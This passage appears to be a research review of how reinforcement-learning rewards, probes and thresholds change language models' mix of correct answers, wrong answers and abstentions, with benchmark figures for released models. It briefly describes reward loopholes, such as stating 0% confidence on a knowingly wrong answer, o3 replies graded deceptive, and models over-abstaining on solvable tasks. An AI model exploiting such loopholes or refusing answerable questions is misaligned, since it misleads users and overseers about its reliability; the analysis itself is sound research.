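With documents, training with the three-way reward led to 3.7 fewer correct answers and 20.1 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than training with the correctness reward. That is a good trade unless a wrong answer does less than about a fifth as much harm as a correct one does good. Without documents, the model gave slightly fewer correct answers than before training. Correct answers can fall further. Across four question sets without documents, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct's correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell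 from 61.4% to 12.9%.

Changing the reward for abstaining shifted the mix of answers further. When given documents, Llama answered 57.7% of questions correctly and 26.9% wrongly with a reward of −0.5, and 50.5% correctly and 15.8% wrongly with a reward of +0.5. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 per 100 questions and correct answers by 1.1. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 reduced wrong answers by only 3.6 more and correct answers by another 6.1.

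The method also depends on a good grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded answers with a simple rule-based check, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got none right. Such a strict check probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, which makes answering look riskier than it is.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A three-way reward builds one threshold into the model. Another option is to train the model to state how likely its answer is to be right and let each user decide which answers to accept. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers, analyzes what could be wrong and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

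reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
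| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the chance that the answer is right and q is the model's stated confidence. For any answer, this is highest when q equals p. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Some other confidence scores leave this loophole open even when correct answers earn a point. With a logarithmic score, for example, an answer given with an honest 50% confidence has an expected reward of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0.

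Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions, so the model often had to answer with information missing. In the test, the model trained with RLCR answered 62.1% of questions correctly, compared with 63.0% for ordinary RLVR. Neither model abstained, so all the remaining answers were wrong. RLCR barely changed the mix of answers, but it reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap was also smaller with RLCR than with RLVR (0.21 compared with 0.46), but it was still large.

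The reward reduced the gap more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Adding that analysis to the RLVR model's replies reduced its gap only from 0.37 to 0.34, while leaving it out of the RLCR model's replies raised the gap from 0.03 to 0.09.

To make a model abstain, a developer has to withhold answers below some level of confidence, which works only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one 69% of the time with RLCR. The RLVR model's stated confidence was no better than chance, at 50%, but the probabilities it gave to the words of its answers ranked them correctly 72% of the time. The RLVR model therefore contained useful information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect. On the other six datasets, RLCR did better than these word probabilities, at 68% against 60%.

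### Learning from abandoned attempts

If a model never abstains, a three-way reward has no abstentions to reinforce. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, supply the missing abstentions by rewriting failures. They use Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a list of numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It needs no factual knowledge and becomes harder as the list grows. Their method, CaRL, has four steps:

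1. The model makes 16 attempts at a puzzle. A correct solution earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong solution −1.
2. For each wrong attempt, the training program keeps the reasoning, removes the final answer and inserts an apology for not solving the puzzle. The model then adds a summary of how far it got.
3. The rewritten attempt earns 0 and joins the group alongside the original.
4. GRPO updates the model on the enlarged group.

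If all 16 attempts are wrong, they all earn −1 and the model learns nothing from the original group. Adding 16 copies rewritten as abstentions, which earn 0, makes the average −0.5, so each abstention is 0.5 above average. If 12 attempts are right and 4 are wrong, the average with the 4 copies is (12 − 4)/20 = 0.4, so each abstention is 0.4 below average. The copies therefore train the model to abstain only on puzzles where more than half of its attempts are wrong.

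| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | None | 59.7% | 26.4% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | Three-way reward | 62.7% | 36.8% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | CaRL | 61.0% | 2.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 63.3% | 28.9% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3 14B | Three-way reward | 68.2% | 7.2% | 24.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | CaRL | 67.3% | 0.3% | 32.5% |

CaRL removed nearly all the wrong answers without reducing the correct ones. The three-way reward alone worked fairly well for the 14B model but almost eliminated abstention in the 8B model. Guan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of abstentions to reinforce. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 8B model abstained on about 14% of the puzzles before training and the 14B model on only 8%.

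The effect was weaker on other tasks. On Sudoku, the 8B model's wrong answers fell from 47.5% to 23.1% and its abstentions rose from 5.6% to 30.6%, while correct answers stayed at about 46%. On the GPQA science questions, its wrong answers fell from 40.2% to 23.0% and its abstentions rose from zero to 18.7%, while correct answers fell slightly, from 59.9% to 58.3%.

Supervised training on a mixture of correct solutions and abstentions transferred much worse than CaRL. It nearly matched CaRL on Countdown, but the 8B model then abstained on 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none. Wei and colleagues also used supervised tuning to teach a model to reply "I don't know" to CRAG questions beyond its knowledge, and the model then abstained on 91% of grade-school mathematics problems and solved 2%. Their three-way reward left the model's accuracy on those problems intact.

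### Reflection before the final answer

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, combine abstention with a check of the reasoning. The model writes its reasoning, then a reflection that judges its draft answer correct, wrong or uncertain, and finally an answer or "I don't know". The reflection earns +1 if its verdict fits the draft and −1 if it doesn't, with "uncertain" treated as a verdict of wrong. A second reward depends on all 16 attempts at the question:

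- If at least one attempt is correct, correct answers earn +1 and abstentions −1.
- If none is correct, abstentions earn +1.

Other rewards cover correctness and format. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the standard Qwen2.5 7B Instruct model answered 49.8% of problems correctly and 50.2% incorrectly. The version trained with REIN answered 50.9% correctly and 32.6% incorrectly, and abstained on 16.5%. In the same tests, TruthRL produced 48.7% correct answers, 36.3% wrong answers and 15.0% abstentions.

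REIN's rule strongly favors answering. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. Abstaining on a question that the model gets wrong 19 times out of 20 would therefore lose reward more than half the time. Huang and colleagues report that REIN cuts a "hallucination proxy" by 58% to 72%, but the proxy counts only wrong answers that the reflection had approved. Total wrong answers fell by about a third on MATH.

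### Setting the threshold after training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, argue that developers can do at least as well without teaching a model to abstain. They first object that researchers compare such models at different levels of coverage (the share of questions answered), which hides how well each model decides when to abstain. Suppose one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy, while another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident.

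They solve this by comparing methods at equal coverage. If a model trained to abstain answers 60% of the questions, the competing system answers the 60% for which its confidence is highest. The better method has the lower risk, which is the share of given answers that are wrong.

At a fixed coverage c, a method can reduce risk by answering better or by choosing better which answers to withhold:

risk = r/c − G − D(1 − c)/c.

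Here r is the share of questions the model got wrong before using the method, and D is the share of abstentions that replaced wrong answers. G is the net number of wrong answers turned into right ones, divided by the number of questions attempted. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 40, including 32 that it used to get wrong, and corrects 3 of its other mistakes. It now gets 50 − 32 − 3 = 15 of the 60 questions it attempts wrong, a risk of 25%. Without the 3 corrections, the risk would be 30%.

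Zhang and colleagues applied this breakdown to TruthRL and to the same models before training, with a confidence threshold added. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without retrieved documents.

| Method | Abstentions that replaced wrong answers |
|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.3% |
| Threshold on the probability of the answer's words | 59.5% |
| Threshold on the model's own judgment of whether its answer is true | 74.8% |
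| Threshold on agreement among ten further answers | 84.6% |

With the best confidence measure, an untrained model chose what to withhold as well as TruthRL did. TruthRL still had a lower risk because it answered better, with a net gain of about 5 corrected answers per 100 attempted. Ordinary training for accuracy can provide that gain too, so Zhang and colleagues propose a two-step method called TAPS:

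1. Train the model with GRPO, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.
2. Have a separate estimator score each answer, and withhold answers that score below a chosen threshold.

The first step uses the kind of reward that makes abstention disappear, but this does no harm because the decision to abstain is now made outside the model. The most reliable estimator was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations at the end of a reply to predict whether the answer is correct. The table compares the probe's average risk on the three question sets with TruthRL's, both at TruthRL's coverage.

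| Model | Average coverage | TruthRL | Untrained model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 48% | 28.6% | 34.9% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 28.1% | 29.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70% | 24.1% | 29.8% | 25.6% |

Zhang and colleagues also trained TruthRL with rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining. Across all 27 comparisons, TAPS had the lower risk in 17, and its average risk was 1.5 percentage points lower. This advantage came entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model of the three, where TAPS was 5.1 points better; on the other two models, it was 0.3 points worse. The results show that a threshold can match training to abstain, but not that it is generally better. On Natural Questions with Qwen3 8B, TruthRL answered about half the questions, giving about 32 correct and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. At the same coverage, TAPS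 gave about 34 correct and 17 wrong.

A stronger argument for TAPS is that a developer can change its coverage at any time by moving the threshold. Changing TruthRL's coverage means training another model, and even that had little effect here. In eight of nine combinations of model and question set, the three rewards for abstaining produced coverages within 5 points of one another. When Zhang and colleagues raised the reward from −1 to −0.9, coverage dropped abruptly, although in theory a reward of −0.9 should make a model abstain only when its chance of being right is below 5%. Further increases changed coverage little.

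GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may be part of the reason. In a group of four wrong answers rewarded −1 and four abstentions, the abstentions score +1 and the wrong answers −1 after the division, whether the reward for abstaining is −0.9 or 0. On questions the model never gets right, the size of the abstention reward therefore makes no difference as long as it is above −1. This does not explain why the same change in reward raised abstention from 15% to 34% in Wei and colleagues' own tests, which included retrieved documents.

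The probe in TAPS needs graded answers for training and access to the model's activations, which users of most commercial models don't have. Sampling ten more answers avoids both requirements but takes much more computation. Accuracy training can also weaken the model's confidence signals, as it did for Llama, so the developer has to refit the probe afterward. Adding a probe to TruthRL on Qwen3 8B sometimes gave better results than TAPS at low coverage, though TAPS was better on two of the three question sets near TruthRL's normal coverage. The added probe could only withhold more answers, because there was no answer to restore where TruthRL had already abstained.

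### Doubt signals without labels

R-Tuning, TruthRL and the probe all require knowing which training answers are right. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tested whether a model's own probabilities could replace that information. They had each model answer the training questions and calculated the average log-probability of the words in each answer. They then trained the model to say "I'm not sure" to the questions whose answers scored lowest, and to give its own original answer, right or wrong, to the rest.

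They compared this with supervised tuning that used correctness labels to choose which questions should get "I'm not sure." Across six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they found no statistically detectable difference in risk at roughly equal coverage. For Llama 3.1 8B, 16.4% of the answers were wrong after training without labels and 14.9% after training with them, compared with 44.5% before training. The test had 700 questions and each version was trained only once, so the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

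The models with low error rates also abstained on most questions. The Llama model trained without labels answered only 38% of them, giving about 32 correct answers, 6 wrong answers and 62 abstentions per 100 questions. If the original model answered every question, it got about 55 per 100 right, so training reduced correct answers by more than 20 per 100. The other five models answered between 8% and 28% of the questions.

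The same kind of probability was the weakest signal in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their models reasoned before answering, while Asaria and colleagues had theirs answer directly. Once an answer appears in a reasoning trace, the model is likely to repeat it with high probability even if it is wrong, so this signal may suit direct answers better. It also misses confident errors. In an error analysis that must have used a looser threshold, 36% of all questions received confident wrong answers.

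### Dependence on instructions

A model may learn to abstain only when the prompt invites it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns more on average than abstaining when the chance of being correct is above 10%. On TriviaQA, Qwen3 4B's correct answers rose from 33.7% to 41.2% and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 18.8%, leaving about 40% of questions without a definite answer. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, but correct answers also fell, from 2.7% to 0.7%.

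In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, even though half of the training prompts had also lacked the instruction. The model may have abstained so rarely without the instruction that training had few or no such abstentions to reinforce, which is the shortage that CaRL addresses.

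Wang and colleagues describe this result in a single paragraph, without naming the model or giving detailed figures, so it needs to be replicated. Their main experiments also show that models trained to abstain on one task can start abstaining on others. After the models learned to abstain on short questions, Qwen3 4B declined about 30% of a set of requests for long factual answers, and a second model declined about 20%.

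The finding matters for the comparison with TAPS because, for TruthRL, Zhang and colleagues instructed the model to reply "I don't know" when uncertain, so their results do not show how often it would abstain without that instruction. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each conversation.

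## How the mix has changed in released models

Most published training experiments on abstention use small open models. The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely explain how they reward abstention, but many of their test results can be split into correct answers, wrong answers and unanswered questions.

### From o1 to o3

The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) gives each model's accuracy and hallucination rate on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. If the hallucination rate is the share of all responses that are wrong, as in OpenAI's later gpt-oss card, subtracting both rates from 100% gives the share of questions without a definite answer. For questions about people, that share can include privacy refusals as well as abstentions.

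| Test | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

On PersonQA, o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 but also answered more questions correctly. It attempted 29 more questions per 100, which added 12 correct answers and 17 wrong ones. This improves the overall score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the credit for a right one. On SimpleQA, o3 attempted 9 more questions per 100 but gave only 2 more correct answers.

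The card does not define the rate precisely. If it were instead the share of attempted answers that were wrong, o1 would have answered 9% of PersonQA questions wrongly and o3 29%, so wrong answers would still have increased.

OpenAI similarly suggests that o3 makes more true claims and more false ones because it makes more claims overall, but says the cause needs more research. Rewarding only correct answers during training would produce this pattern. However, OpenAI also trained o1 with reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning alone cannot explain the difference between the two models.

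### The GPT-5 and GPT-6 families

The *GPT-5 System Card* compares gpt-5-main, which answers quickly, with its predecessor GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering, with its predecessor o3. The table shows results on SimpleQA without web access.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong share of non-correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
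| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 35% |

Both successors gave 5 or 6 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, mostly because they left more questions unanswered. The small models abstained far more often. The smallest, gpt-5-thinking-nano, left 58% of the questions unanswered. Gpt-5-thinking-mini left about half unanswered, while the model it replaced, o4-mini, constantly guessed.

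The o3 card attributes o4-mini's poor PersonQA results to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge and "tend to hallucinate more". In the GPT-5 family, the smallest model gave fewer wrong answers than the largest, gpt-5-thinking, because it abstained much more often. When it did answer, it was wrong 74% of the time, compared with 42% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI does not explain the difference in abstention. The larger model may recognize more of the names in the questions, and a familiar name can lead a model to answer even when it lacks the particular fact. OpenAI may also have trained the models differently.

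OpenAI says it added tasks to gpt-5-thinking's training that were partly or wholly impossible, such as questions about a missing image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not complete them. When OpenAI then tested the model on questions about images with the images removed, its grader classed 9% of the replies as deceptive, compared with 87% of o3's. On the broader AbstentionBench, abstention rose only from 44% to 53%. The small improvement on SimpleQA suggests that learning to notice missing information does little to stop a model from guessing at obscure facts.

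In longer replies, a model can leave out a doubtful claim without abstaining. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in the GPT-5 system card, covers prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with web search available. It shows the percentage of claims that were false and the number of correct claims per reply. If every claim was either correct or false, these two figures give the approximate number of false claims per reply.

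| Model | Correct claims per reply | False claims per reply | Replies with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 1.0 | 20.6% |
| gpt-5-main | 5.9 | 0.6 | 11.6% |
| o3 | 7.7 | 1.1 | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.2 | 0.3 | 4.8% |

Both new models made fewer correct claims as well as fewer false ones. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made 0.9 fewer correct claims per reply and 0.4 fewer false ones. If GPT-4o had made as few claims as gpt-5-main but kept its own error rate, it would have made about 0.8 false claims per reply, so making fewer claims accounts for a little under half of the drop in false claims. For gpt-5-thinking, a lower error rate accounts for most of the drop.

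OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucination differently. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error by an earlier model, and checked whether the new model made any error and whether it repeated the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at very low reasoning settings. The test cannot show how the mix changed, because a model can avoid repeating an error either by giving the right fact or by leaving the claim out. It may also favor Astra, because OpenAI chose conversations in which earlier models had made errors.

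### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience allows comparisons between developers because Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompt, one that discourages guessing. Jackson and colleagues used an agent built on GPT-5 to write the questions from authoritative sources and to revise or remove unclear ones. They acknowledge that this could favor models from the same family. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Models answer from memory, without tools.

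One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke (a fuel made from coal) to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grader marks a reply as not attempted if it admits ignorance, even if it then suggests two possible answers. SimpleQA's instructions are stricter about replies with several answers, so some hedges that are wrong under SimpleQA would count as not attempted here.

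Since the benchmark's hallucination rate is the wrong share of non-correct responses, the wrong share of all responses is

wrong = hallucination rate × (100% − accuracy).

It also equals accuracy minus the net score. The table applies these formulas to results from the first version of the benchmark, published between November 2025 and February 2026.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
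|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 23.5% | 23.5% | 50% |

GPT-5 guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, even though the prompt discouraged guessing. In the article that launched the benchmark, Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates. Anthropic's earlier models had also been relatively cautious. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 29% of questions correctly, answered 36% incorrectly and left 35% unanswered, while GPT-4o left only about 1% unanswered.

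### Gemini's falling hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 50% for its successor, while accuracy stayed at about 53%. At that accuracy, the lower rate means about 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, which is consistent with the reported 17-point rise in the net score. Nearly all of those wrong answers became abstentions or partial answers.

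In most training experiments, models that learned to abstain also lost some correct answers, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had no net loss. Google may have trained it to abstain very selectively, or the model may have learned new facts that offset the correct answers it lost by abstaining more. Longer reasoning is an unlikely cause, since the model used only about 2% more tokens than its predecessor across Artificial Analysis's full set of tests. Google does not appear to have explained the change publicly.

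In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The firm removed the 600 questions it had already published and those that had become too easy to separate stronger models from weaker ones, then added new questions and corrected others. GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader. Most models score lower on the new version, and the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

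In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results as of December 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) and Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning) have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by abstaining.

Some of the drop in hallucination rate from 50% to 4% could come from the new version of the benchmark, but removing easy questions would not cause it directly. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked 100 questions, and Artificial Analysis then removed 20 that it got right. Its accuracy would fall from 53% to 41%, but its hallucination rate would still be 50%, because correct answers are not part of that calculation. The new questions and the new grader could change the rate, but probably not by this much.

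The three highest net scores in the published rankings are 67, 65 and 64, all from Claude Fable 5.2 at different reasoning settings, so Carbon's net score is at most 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 66%. At 66%, Carbon would answer about 1% of questions wrongly and give a partial answer or none on 33%. With 50% accuracy, those shares would be 2% and 48%. In either case, it would leave far more questions unanswered than Gemini 3 Pro did on the old version.

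### Claude's rising accuracy

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current benchmark because it answers many questions correctly. The other shares in the table are calculated from the model's accuracy and net score at three reasoning settings.

| Reasoning setting | Correct | Net score | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 10% | 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 9% | 59% |
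| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 9% | 57% |

So few responses are not correct that rounding makes the hallucination rate uncertain. At the maximum setting, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. With more reasoning, the model gives slightly more correct answers, but there is no clear change in how often it guesses. These results cover only the three highest settings, so they don't show what would happen with little or no reasoning.

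In late 2025, Claude models had the lowest hallucination rates, while Gemini 3 Pro was accurate but almost always guessed when it didn't know. Gemini 4 is now the more cautious family, and Fable gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. But Fable misses few questions, so only about 12 of its responses per 100 are wrong, compared with 31 for Claude 4.1 Opus on the older and easier set.

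Developers now have a commercial reason to train models to abstain. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's best-known ranking. Accuracy counts for 10% and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) for 5%. The hallucination rates of Google's models fell after the benchmark appeared, but the timing alone does not show that Google was responding to it.

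This formula can also lower a model's score when the model improves. At its maximum setting, Fable earns 7.9 index points for accuracy and about 2.1 for its hallucination rate. If it correctly answered one more question per 100 instead of abstaining, it would earn 8.0 and 2.0. The total would fall slightly, from 10.04 to 10.00, because the same 12 wrong answers would be a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly.

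### Differences between releases

Figures for the same model can change from one publication to the next. On PersonQA, o4-mini's rate of wrong answers was 48% in the o3 card but 36% in the gpt-oss card, published a few months later, though its accuracy was the same in both. On SimpleQA, o3's accuracy was 49% in its own card and 54% in the GPT-5 card. OpenAI says it tests the latest versions of its earlier models, so their results may differ from those published at launch. A difference of 5 points between two cards may therefore reflect an updated model or a change in the test, which makes comparisons within a single card safer.

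Even a reliable difference between two releases rarely has a single identifiable cause. Developers can change the training text, model size, example replies and rewards at once, and they usually disclose little about any of them. Model size probably explains differences in accuracy better than differences in guessing. Among the open models Jackson and colleagues tested, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, guessed less often than many newer models that scored higher on general tests.

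The big drop from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is therefore good evidence that a developer can sharply reduce guessing without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't show which part of training was responsible. To find that out, outside researchers would need to test the model after each stage of training, as they could with Tülu 3.

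## What hallucination rates measure when the mix changes

A model's hallucination rate can rise even when it gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose an old model and a new one take the same 100-question test. The old model gets 50 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. The new model gets 75 right and 15 wrong, and abstains on 10.

| Measure | Question it answers | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
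| Accuracy | How often does a user get the right answer? | 50% | 75% |
| Coverage | How often does a user get a definite answer? | 70% | 90% |
| Wrong share of all responses | How often does a question lead to a false answer? | 20% | 15% |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | If the model gives an answer, how likely is it to be false? | 29% | 17% |
| Wrong share of non-correct responses | If the model fails to give the right answer, how often does it give a wrong one? | 40% | 60% |

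Everything improves except what AA-Omniscience calls the hallucination rate, the share of non-correct responses that are wrong answers. It rises from 40% (20 out of 50) to 60% (15 out of 25).

The rate can rise even if the new model doesn't guess more readily. Suppose it keeps the old model's 50 correct answers and adds 25 more, 20 in place of abstentions and 5 in place of wrong answers. On the remaining 25 questions, it responds as the old model did, with 15 wrong answers and 10 abstentions. The rate goes up because the old model had abstained on most of the questions that left the calculation. It would have stayed at 40% only if 10 of the new correct answers had replaced wrong ones.

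The same measure can make a worse model look better. A model with 40 correct answers, 22 wrong ones and 38 abstentions has a rate of 37%, below the old model's 40%, even though it gives fewer correct answers and more wrong ones.

Each model's rate covers only the questions that model failed, so the rates are based on different sets of questions. A fairer test of guessing would use only the questions that both models failed. The example has 25 such questions, and each model answers 60% of them wrongly. This calculation requires each model's response to each question, which published totals don't provide.

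The best measure depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs wrong answers as a share of attempted answers. A company offering a model to customers may care more about wrong answers as a share of all responses, or the number of false answers per 100 questions. Wrong answers as a share of non-correct responses are useful for studying guessing when the models have similar accuracy, as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

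### Comparing models at equal coverage

Zhang and colleagues' argument for comparing models at equal coverage applies to the share of attempted answers that are wrong. In the example, the new model's rate is 17% at 90% coverage, and the old model's is 29% at 70% coverage. To compare them fairly, a tester could withhold the new model's 20 least confident answers, which would lower its coverage to 70%. If 9 of those answers were wrong, the new model would be left with 64 right answers and 6 wrong ones, a rate of 9%. The original figures would then understate its advantage. If the new model had lower coverage than the old one, they could overstate it.

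Kalai and colleagues ran OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini (called gpt-5-thinking-mini in the GPT-5 system card) on SimpleQA twice. The first prompt contained only the question. The second added that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

| Prompt | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
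| Question only | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| Told to guess | GPT-5-mini | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Given only the question, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini has slightly higher coverage, and the difference is statistically significant.

The results also help explain why GPT-5-mini gives so many fewer wrong answers in ordinary use. The models have about the same knowledge, so most of the difference comes from GPT-5-mini abstaining more often. When it could abstain, GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it answered. If those answers stayed the same in the second run, only about 9% of its extra guesses were right (5.8 out of 61.7 per 100 questions), so it had mostly been abstaining where it would have been wrong.

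### Abstentions in research on detectors

A hallucination detector is a program that predicts whether a model's answer is false, for example from the model's activations or the probabilities of its words. Researchers train and test detectors on answers they have labeled as hallucinated or not. An abstention doesn't fit either label well, but most studies have to put it under one.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on some language models and tests it on others. It labels a reply truthful if the reply agrees with the reference answer or states that the model does not know. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) studies whether detectors carry over between English and Arabic. It uses GPT-4o to label the replies, with instructions never to count "I don't know", "I am not sure" or "it depends" as a hallucination, on the grounds that a model that declines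 to guess is not making anything up.

Other studies count refusals as hallucinations. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) labels a reply factual if it contains the text of the reference answer and hallucinated otherwise. Abstentions and safety refusals therefore usually count as hallucinations, and the researchers acknowledge that this penalizes appropriate abstention. Suresh and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of five open models and deliberately grouped refusals with hallucinations, because they wanted to find correct answers and a refusal doesn't contain one.

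Either choice is reasonable for some purpose, but the rates are not comparable. If a model gives 60 correct answers, 15 wrong ones and 25 abstentions, its hallucination rate is 15% under the rule in *CHORD* and 40% under the rule Suresh and colleagues used. The gap is wider for models that abstain often. Based on the results in OpenAI's system card, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have a rate of 26% on SimpleQA under the first rule and 78% under the second.

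For the models that Suresh and colleagues tested, the choice probably mattered little. They searched the replies for phrases such as "don't know" and "unable", and found them in at most 1.4% of the models' standard replies to factual test questions. When they sampled replies with more randomness, the share rose to as much as 10%. These figures are slightly too high, because some ordinary answers contain the same phrases. The choice would matter more for a newer model that abstains on a quarter of its questions.

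The labels also affect how good a detector appears to be. Suppose a detector gives a wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a correct one 70% of the time, and can recognize every abstention from its wording. If the labels count abstentions as hallucinations, the detector can learn to give them the highest scores. With the mix of 60, 15 and 25, a reply labeled as a hallucination then scores higher than a correct answer

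(15 × 70% + 25 × 100%) / 40 ≈ 89%

of the time. If the labels count abstentions as truthful, the detector can learn to give them the lowest scores, and the figure is

(60 × 70% + 25 × 100%) / 85 ≈ 79%.

In both cases, the detector still distinguishes a wrong answer from a correct one 70% of the time. Researchers could avoid this inflation by testing the detector only on definite answers and reporting the number of abstentions separately.

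### Automatic labels compared with human ones

Labels for definite answers can also be unreliable. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic and human labels on 900 answers. Three small open models each answered 300 questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labeled all the answers. A second labeled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90% of those.

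The annotators counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false detail. If the reference answer is "Paris", "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination because the date is false. "Paris, the capital of France" is acceptable, although the reference does not mention France, and "I am not sure" does not count as a hallucination either.

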